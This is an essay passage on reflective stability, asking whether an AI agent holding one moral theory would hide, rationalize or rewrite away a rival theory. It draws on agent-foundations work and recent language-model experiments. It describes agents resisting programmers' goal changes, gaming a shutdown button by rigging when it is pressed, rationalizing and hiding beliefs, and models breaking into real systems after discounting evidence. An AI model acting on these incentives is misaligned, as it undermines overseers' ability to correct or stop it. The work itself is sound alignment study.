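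The same method could reveal whether an agent was protecting M. Researchers could write pairs of arguments with the same structure and equally plausible premises, one supporting M and the other supporting C, and ask the agent to grade each in a separate conversation. An agent that consistently found more faults in the arguments for C would be holding them to a higher standard. Honest believers in M might do this a little too, because people reasonably examine an argument more closely when they think its conclusion is false.

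In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. In the rest, the models gave other reasons for the new answer. An agent could likewise defend M with arguments that had nothing to do with why it believed M.

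An experiment by Howe and Carroll, *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), comes closer to the position of an agent that has just found C. They trained models with reinforcement learning, which rewards certain behaviour, and then gave them instructions that conflicted with that training. The models often kept to their training, producing plausible justifications for breaking the instructions and playing down the possible harm. Most of the best reasoning models could detect this in the justifications, but smaller models missed some of it and were occasionally persuaded.

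An agent that was rewarded in training for following M, and later came to believe C, might behave similarly. It would keep doing what M requires and conclude each time that C recommended the same thing. Its conduct would stay the same, which anyone who wanted M to last might welcome. But the agent would have learned to use C to justify whatever it was already inclined to do, and it could excuse a theft just as easily.

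In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (May 2026), Rakshit, Zhang and Shen tested whether reasoning brings a model's advice closer to the values it professes. They assembled 4,941 situations in which someone asks for advice, and removed any explicit mention of values. For each situation, a model first stated whether good advice would encourage, discourage or be neutral towards each of ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. It then gave advice in two separate tasks, directly in one and after four steps of reasoning in the other. Two GPT-4.1 models judged which values the advice supported.

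The researchers compared four models on the same 500 situations. In the table, 1 would mean that the advice matched the stated values perfectly.

| Model | Advice given directly | Advice given after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

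Reasoning made the match slightly worse in three of the four models and slightly better in Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-4o often mentioned values such as power, achievement and stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of its advice, though it was more likely to keep security. Rakshit and colleagues suspect that models learn to recognise many values in pretraining, and that later training leads them to favour socially acceptable responses. They also tried to close the gap with a system of several models that compared the values in a response with a target and corrected the response. Rewriting the final advice worked better than correcting the reasoning.

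These results do not establish that the models were rationalizing. A model might depart from its stated values because it had thought of something better, and the differences are small. The automated judge agreed with human annotators only fairly well, and none of the four models was among the strongest available in 2026. But the study is evidence against the idea that thinking longer is enough to make an agent's theory and conduct agree. An agent could reason from M and act on something else, or reason from C and keep acting as it learned to under M, without noticing the mismatch.

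Protected belief may also have occurred in real events. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four security tests in which Claude models broke into real computer systems after testers had wrongly told them that they were in a simulation. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that they were not in a simulation. The belief was convenient because it allowed the models to finish their tasks. But they could have simply trusted the testers too much, a mistake that someone with no stake in the answer might also make.

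## Reflective stability in agent foundations

An agent that can rewrite itself has another way to end the conflict between C and M. Instead of keeping the two beliefs apart, it could change its own code so that it holds only one of them, or build a successor that does. Researchers in agent foundations, who study idealised reasoners mathematically, ask which of its features such an agent would keep. *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the difficulties for agents that are part of the world they act on. Such agents have to reason about themselves as physical systems, with parts that they can modify and that may work against each other.

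### What an agent would keep

A property of an agent is reflectively stable if the agent, free to build a successor or modify its own code, would choose only designs that share the property. Reflective consistency is weaker and requires only that the agent would approve of a design that shares the property, though it might also approve of others.

In *Reflective stability*, an entry in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, Yudkowsky gives the examples of a satisficer and a paperclip maximiser. A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough, such as any plan it expects to produce at least 1,000 paperclips. It would approve of building another satisficer that makes 1,000, but also a maximiser that makes a million. Satisficing is therefore reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A paperclip maximiser's goal is stable, though that does not make it a good goal. The maximiser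 would build only other paperclip maximisers, because it expects any other successor to make fewer paperclips.

Agents that choose by consequences generally have reason to keep their current goals. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* gives the example of Gandhi being offered a pill that would make him want to murder people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die and knows that he would murder people later if he took it. An agent with almost any other goal can likewise reason that a future self with a different goal would do less to achieve its present goal.

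However, an agent that wants to keep its goal can still fail to do so, because it may not understand its own code well enough to know which changes would preserve that goal. Arbital suggests that such an agent might want a safe way to improve itself but lack one, or might be too cautious to modify itself at all.

The general claim also has exceptions. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the philosopher Gallow considered agents with randomly selected desires and found a bias towards preserving those desires, but no guarantee. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions situations in which other agents' actions depend on an agent's goals.

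Parfit described such a situation, in which nobody can lie convincingly and people can make agreements that benefit everyone if everyone keeps them. Each person would do better still by breaking his own promise, but others will exclude a man if they know he always puts himself first. He therefore has a selfish reason to become someone who keeps promises even when breaking them would benefit him. Parfit added that if he could do this only by changing his beliefs about what is rational, then by the man's own theory, he should change them. Many of the reasons for hiding C have the same form, since they concern how people would treat an agent if they knew it believed C.

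### C and M as designs

The Gandhi argument is about what an agent wants, while C is a belief about what makes acts right. An agent that wants the best outcome can judge every possible successor by the outcomes it would produce and conclude that the best successor would not believe C.

Suppose an agent has to choose between two designs, one that believes M and one that believes C. Under C, a design's score depends on how good the outcomes would be each year, and under M, it depends on how well the design's conduct would meet M's requirements. The scores are invented.

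| Measure | M-believer | C-believer | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| C's | 100 | 80 | M-believer |
| M's | 100 | 60 | M-believer |

An agent that starts out believing C chooses to become an M-believer, and an M-believer chooses to stay one, so belief in M is a fixed point. Belief in C is not stable, and here not even reflectively consistent, because a maximiser does not approve of the second-best design.

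The agent made this choice because it wanted the best outcome, but it may stop wanting that once it adopts M. If only its belief changes, it still cares about outcomes and might reconsider when circumstances change. If M also replaces that concern, the agent consults only the second row from then on. Suppose the world changes and an M-believer's score on C's measure falls from 100 to 70. Believing C would now be better by C's measure, but this agent would keep choosing M, which is the loss of correction that Parfit feared.

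The second row also assumes that M ranks designs by a score, which may be false. A morality that forbids stealing even to prevent two other thefts does not require people to minimise theft. A believer in M might refuse to become a C-believer simply because she would be making herself into someone who steals. Like Gandhi, she would choose to remain as she is, but for a different reason.

The fixed point disappears if M includes a duty to follow moral evidence. Suppose an M-believer finds strong arguments for C, and M's measure deducts 50 points from a design that ignores such arguments. By that measure, staying with M now scores 50 and believing C scores 60, so the agent switches to C. It then uses C's measure, which scores believing M at 100 and believing C at 80, so it removes the evidence and switches back to M. It then finds the arguments again, and the cycle repeats.

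Going round in this way can still be better, by C's measure, than believing C all the time. Suppose the agent believes M for nine years, then C for one, and each round costs 30 points for the work of changing. The yearly average is

(9 × 100 + 80 − 30) / 10 = 95,

compared with 80 for a permanent C-believer. But if the agent is capable enough to find C again after a single year of believing M, the average is (100 + 80 − 30) / 2 = 75, and it would do better to stay with C.

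A permanent M-believer without the duty scores 100, so leaving the duty out seems best by C's standard. But the duty may itself do some good, for example by leading the agent to notice mistakes in M. In the nine-year case, keeping it would be better by that standard if this good came to more than 5 points a year. M would also probably not be much like ordinary morality without the duty. Most people think a slave owner ought to have listened to arguments against slavery, and an agent that was free to ignore moral arguments would have to disagree.

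### Belief or preference

An AI that kept improving its understanding of the world would probably fix some of its faults without anyone's help, because an accurate model of the world is useful for almost any goal. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* gives the examples of an AI that has trouble with general relativity, plays poker badly or crashes when it sees a picture of a dolphin. But the AI would not fix a preference for paperclips over human flourishing, because by its own standard that preference is not a fault. The entry calls a feature like this a reflectively consistent degree of freedom, meaning that it can take many different values and an agent with any one of them would choose to keep it.

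David Hume held a similar view of people. As the *AGI Safety Literature Review* summarises it, he argued that reason serves the passions and cannot create them. On this view, an agent could become extremely intelligent without ever finding a reason to abandon its basic preferences.

How long M would last therefore depends on whether the agent holds M as a belief or as a basic preference. If it believes that theft is wrong in itself, it should care whether this is true, and the arguments for C and the facts about its training are both relevant to that. If it simply has a strong preference not to steal, it can accept all those arguments and facts and still not want to steal.

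But an agent faces less pressure to correct a false moral belief than a false belief about gravity. A false theory of gravity leads to failed predictions, whereas an agent that wrongly believes theft is wrong in itself can still predict as well as anyone what thieves will do and how their victims will suffer. The pressure to correct its moral belief is only indirect, and arises because the agent applies its general habits of reasoning to ethics too, or because the belief depends on factual claims it can check. Language models most readily rejected implanted facts that conflicted with a great deal they already knew, and a moral belief may conflict with much less.

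A belief can be as stable as a preference if no evidence could change it. Arbital points out that a Bayesian agent would by default build successors with its own priors, or with those priors updated on what it has learned since. If an agent gives C a prior of exactly zero, no argument will raise it. A tiny but nonzero prior is much less safe. If C starts at one in a million and the agent meets twenty independent arguments that each double the odds, the odds end up slightly better than even.

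Developers might prefer to install M as a preference for this reason, but M would then be harder to correct. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argue in *Corrigibility* (2015) that an agent with one goal has a default incentive to stop its programmers from giving it another, even if it knows that they meant to give it the other goal from the start. An agent that preferred M could therefore learn that its developers believed C, understand why they chose M, and still resist them if M stopped doing good and they tried to replace it.

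Cognitivists and non-cognitivists may disagree about whether this agent accepts M. For a cognitivist, accepting M means believing that certain acts are wrong. An agent with a mere aversion to theft does not accept M, and could believe C at the same time, as Clare does while she loves her child. The stable preference would then make the agent act as M requires without hiding C. For a non-cognitivist, moral judgements express attitudes, so having the right stable attitudes may be all there is to accepting M. But non-cognitivists usually think that argument can change attitudes. Someone may stop disapproving of something after learning that her disapproval rested on a factual mistake, or that it conflicts with her other attitudes.

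Developers might also avoid fixing M in advance. In the discussion below Arbital's entry, one commenter proposes building a system that defers to the judgements people would reach on reflection. Such a system would have something like the duty to follow moral evidence, with human reflection as the evidence, so it would adopt C if people would on reflection. Another commenter worries that a system trained to predict which acts people approve of might learn something close to consequentialism, because that is a compact summary of most of their approvals, and then go badly wrong in unusual cases. This would repeat Sidgwick's pattern, with a learning algorithm in place of a philosopher.

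### Other theories that recommend a replacement

Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, and it can recommend a successor that decides differently. The standard case is Newcomb's problem. You may take a closed box alone, or the closed box and an open one that contains $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Your choice cannot change what is in the closed box, so causal decision theory recommends taking both.

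If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, people who take only the closed box receive $990,000 on average, and people who take both receive $11,000. If a causal decision theorist can rewrite itself before the predictor examines it, becoming an agent that takes one box would cause the predictor to put the million in, so causal decision theory recommends the change. If the predictor has already examined the agent, a rewrite would have no effect on the money, and the theory still recommends taking both boxes.

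Researchers call the resulting design "son of CDT". It takes one box if the predictor made its prediction after the agent rewrote itself, and both boxes if the prediction came earlier. Updateless decision theory, a rival that chooses the best overall policy, takes one box in either case. Arbital describes both theories as apparently consistent under reflection, in different ways. Agents that improve themselves therefore need not end up with the same theory, and a mistake in the first theory may permanently affect its successors.

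Like causal decision theory (CDT), C recommends its own replacement. But the replacement CDT recommends, known as son of CDT, does not have to believe anything false. It can know exactly why its maker built it and that taking the second box would bring it another $1,000, and still not take that box. Son of CDT is therefore a better model for an agent that knowingly keeps M's rules than for one that has to believe M.

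In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis studied a related problem about trust. An inductive method is a systematic way of using evidence to decide how strongly to believe things. People want an accurate method, but they need a method to estimate each one's accuracy. Lewis compares this to consumer magazines that rank each other, so that a reader would have to know which magazine to read to find out which to read.

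Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. Someone who trusts a method that rates another as more accurate should switch to that one, and keep switching until she reaches an immodest method. Immodesty is therefore "a necessary condition for stable trust". But it isn't sufficient, as Lewis shows with a fortune-teller who looked into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing was reliable, and saw the answer "Yes".

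He also gives a mathematical example. Suppose balls come in k colours and someone has drawn s of them, of which sᵢ have colour i. Each of Rudolf Carnap's "λ-methods" gives the probability that the next ball has colour i as

(sᵢ + λ/k) / (s + λ).

This amounts to adding λ imaginary balls to the sample, divided equally among the colours, so a higher λ makes the method more cautious. With two colours and one red ball drawn, λ = 2 gives a probability of 2/3 that the next ball is red, while λ = 0 gives a probability of 1. Lewis proved that, on a standard measure of accuracy, exactly one λ-method is immodest for any given sample. If every ball so far has had the same colour, that method is λ = 0, which is far too confident after one ball. He concluded that the assumptions had to change, perhaps the measure of accuracy.

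In the table, M resembles an immodest method because an M-believer rates M-believers highest. That rating is no more evidence for M than the crystal ball's answer was for crystal-gazing. But C rates belief in M as more useful, not more accurate, so C is not modest in Lewis's sense and a C-believer has no reason to doubt it.

Parfit took another case of this kind from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens a safe full of gold. If the man hands over the gold, the robber will probably kill them all anyway so they can't identify his car. So the man swallows a drug that briefly makes him very irrational. He begs the robber to kill the children he loves, and when the robber tortures him, he asks for more. Threats no longer work on him, and the robber's best course is to run before the police arrive.

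It was rational for the man to take the drug, but Parfit insists that what he does under its influence is still irrational. He uses the case to reject the idea that if it was rational to acquire a motive and would be irrational to lose it, acting on it cannot be irrational. The same reasoning applies under C to an M-believer's refusal to commit a useful theft.

Unlike M, the drug wears off, which is an advantage. The man does not have to stay irrational for years while he reads about Schelling, and he can check afterwards whether the plan worked. An agent could likewise adopt M for one negotiation, and its developers could then restore its belief in C. But this would not make its promises more reliable. If the agent promises on Tuesday to deliver something on Friday, and its developers restore its belief in C on Wednesday, the other party has to trust a C-believer to deliver.

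### Acting as if C were false

Developers who wanted M to last could try to build an agent that never thinks about C and would not want to. Yudkowsky discusses this sort of limit in *epistemic exclusion*. An AI with such an exclusion would not model some part of physical or mathematical reality, or would model it only crudely. He suggests that an AI's makers might want it not to model human minds in detail, so that it could not manipulate its programmers.

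It is hard to hide one fact from a capable reasoner because most facts are connected to many others. Yudkowsky asks how anyone could build an AI that was very good at predicting everything except what was in your basement. To explain your electricity bill and the noises under the floor, it would probably build something that worked as a model of the basement, even if it wasn't labeled as one. His other example is a brilliant mathematician that never knows or cares whether 333 is prime. It would have to avoid noticing that the digits add up to 9, which means that 3 divides the number, and multiplying 3 by 111 would also show it that 333 is not prime.

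C would be at least as hard to exclude. To predict what a hospital manager will fund or what a utilitarian will write next, an agent needs some representation of the idea that better outcomes justify acts, even if it has no name for the idea. Developers might settle for an agent that can model people who believe C but never asks whether they are right. Yudkowsky allows that an imperfect exclusion may be good enough in practice. However, an agent with a duty to follow moral evidence would have a reason to remove the exclusion as soon as it noticed it.

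*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* discusses a test AI whose makers might stop it from reading science fiction. It objects that an AI that isn't allowed to go to the library is a poor model for safety techniques meant to work more widely.

Another approach leaves the agent's beliefs alone and changes what it has reason to do about them. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a guard ready to set off explosives that would destroy an AI if it misbehaves. The AI would normally have a reason to take control of the guard or the explosives, so Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to whether the explosion happens.

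Soares and colleagues study the idea with a shutdown button. An agent should pursue one goal, U_N, unless someone presses the button, and a second goal, U_S, if someone does. If the agent expects less utility from shutdown than from working, it has an incentive to prevent the press. If it expects more, it has an incentive to cause it, perhaps by frightening its programmers. The solution is to add a correction f that makes the two equal for every action a that the agent can take before it learns about the button:

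U = U_N if nobody presses the button, and U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

If the agent expects 10 units from working and 2 from shutdown, the correction is 8, so it expects 10 whether or not the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues prove that, until the agent learns whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly as if it pursued U_N and believed that nobody would press it. The agent can know that a press is likely, but this doesn't affect which action is best.

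Developers could try to treat C in the same way. They might build an agent that follows M but switches to C if a panel of philosophers announces that C is true, with a correction that makes the agent indifferent to the announcement. Nobody would have to hide anything from this agent, because it could read Sidgwick, learn why its developers chose M, and come to think C very probable, and still act as if no announcement were coming.

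The method has two serious faults, and both would carry over to the agent with the panel. To illustrate one, suppose a coin is worth 10 units to an agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then go unpressed only if the coin landed heads, and since the agent acts as if the button won't be pressed, it expects 10. It therefore builds the arm, which shuts it down whenever the coin lands tails. The agent with the panel would have a similar incentive to make the philosophers announce C whenever its plans under M went badly.

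The other fault is that the arrangement is not reflectively stable, because the agent has no reason to pass it on to its successors. Suppose the agent writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Soares and colleagues show that it would not do its work even slightly less well to make the machinery stop when someone presses the button, however dangerous the machinery would otherwise be. Similarly, the agent with the panel would build assistants that ignored the panel if this saved it a second of work. Soares and colleagues report that Armstrong's own version avoids this fault, but still makes agents act as if they had false beliefs and so take bad gambles. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists reflective stability among the aims of this research, meaning that the AI should want to preserve the switch even when it can modify itself.

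### Language models that examine and rewrite themselves

*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) provides early evidence on whether models would change their own preferences. It starts from the observation that long tasks require an agent to abandon a strategy that isn't working and ask what the strategy was for. Ideally, an agent would reconsider any part of its plan if doing so would change what it does next. But an agent that does this consistently will sooner or later reconsider its highest aims. If it behaves well only because of a false belief it has never examined, it will then stop behaving well. An M-believer could start reconsidering its highest aims by asking why it is keeping a promise, then why promises matter.

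Lucassen and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 solve quadratic equations, first by factoring and then, if necessary, with the quadratic formula. They interrupted the models at intervals and asked whether to change approach. GPT-4 became more likely to recommend a change shortly before it made one, as an agent that stepped back for good reasons would. GPT-3.5-turbo did not show this pattern. The researchers intended to use only equations that do not factor, but both worked examples they print do factor, so at least some of the changes were unnecessary.

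They also asked the models which of two cards they preferred in the card game Dominion, and looked for cycles, such as preferring Village to Smithy, Smithy to Market and Market to Village. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers pointed out a cycle and asked whether to remove it, GPT-4 always chose to remove it, under all six wordings of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept it. An agent with GPT-4's tendency might also want to end a cycle between C and M, either by dropping the duty to follow evidence or by staying with C.

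Lucassen and colleagues call their results "very preliminary", and both models are now several generations old. An agent can also judge its preferences about cards by a clear aim, winning the game, but it may have no such aim when choosing between moral theories.

Two models can state the same preference but differ in how easily it can be changed. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares models that reached similar political preferences through different stages of training. When the researchers tried to shift those preferences without retraining, models that had acquired a clear preference in the first stage generally changed less than models that were still neutral after it. An agent's professed belief in M may therefore be a poor guide to how long that belief would last.

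Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested what models would pass on to a successor. They finetuned five open models on statements about what the word "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, goal or preferences. The statements contained no desires, intentions or value judgements. They then asked each model to imagine configuring a successor that would be the last holder of whatever the model identified with. The model could keep or replace what it identified with, and could separately train the successor to identify with what the successor received.

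Models that identified with their goal chose to keep it in 98 percent of responses, and models that identified with their preferences chose to keep them in 96 percent. They almost never chose a successor that shared their view of what "I" means but had a different goal or different preferences. The original models made nearly the same choices about preferences, so the finetuning cannot explain those choices. This fits the idea that a model would be more likely to pass on M if M were one of its own preferences than if M were an opinion. But Hao and Ho measured only answers to multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations.

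In another experiment, models did rewrite part of themselves. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models tools to edit their own system prompts, the instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt, wrote a draft, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then either adopted it or declared itself finished. Depending on the run, the instructions set no goal, asked the model to make itself happier, or asked it to make itself better. Each model did three runs under each of these instructions, for a total of 54.

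Stroganov later checked whether the changes that models made to become better had improved their answers. The same model compared answers written under the old and new prompts without knowing which was which, and a preference counted only if it stayed the same when the answers appeared in the opposite order.

| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
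|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The Claude models always reached a prompt that they left unchanged, usually within a few versions. GPT-4o continued to version 101 in one extended run and described change after change as an improvement, although its answers stayed much the same. Gemini came closest to the cycle between C and M, but it changed its persona and not its moral theory. Asked to make itself happier, it became the Weaver, then replaced the Weaver with the Gardener on the grounds that a tapestry is dead and does not grow. It later found the Gardener's responsibilities a burden and moved on. The same personas returned every four or five versions.

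Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most runs of every model, from the first version onwards. Other values appeared in some versions and disappeared in others. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model later dropped its vocabulary for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once cut its prompt to "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." This version no longer mentioned helpfulness or uncertainty, but the model reported that it worked as well as a longer one.

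Stroganov acknowledges that this measures the values models state, not how they behave. A model can delete a word and go on acting as before, or keep the word and act differently. The models could also edit only their instructions, not their trained weights. When Stroganov asked five of the original models about their values directly, each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than those of any other model. The shared values may therefore have lasted because the models kept writing from the same weights, rather than because they considered giving those values up and decided against it. To find out whether a model would choose to keep M, researchers would have to let it read the case for C and then choose the training its successor receives.
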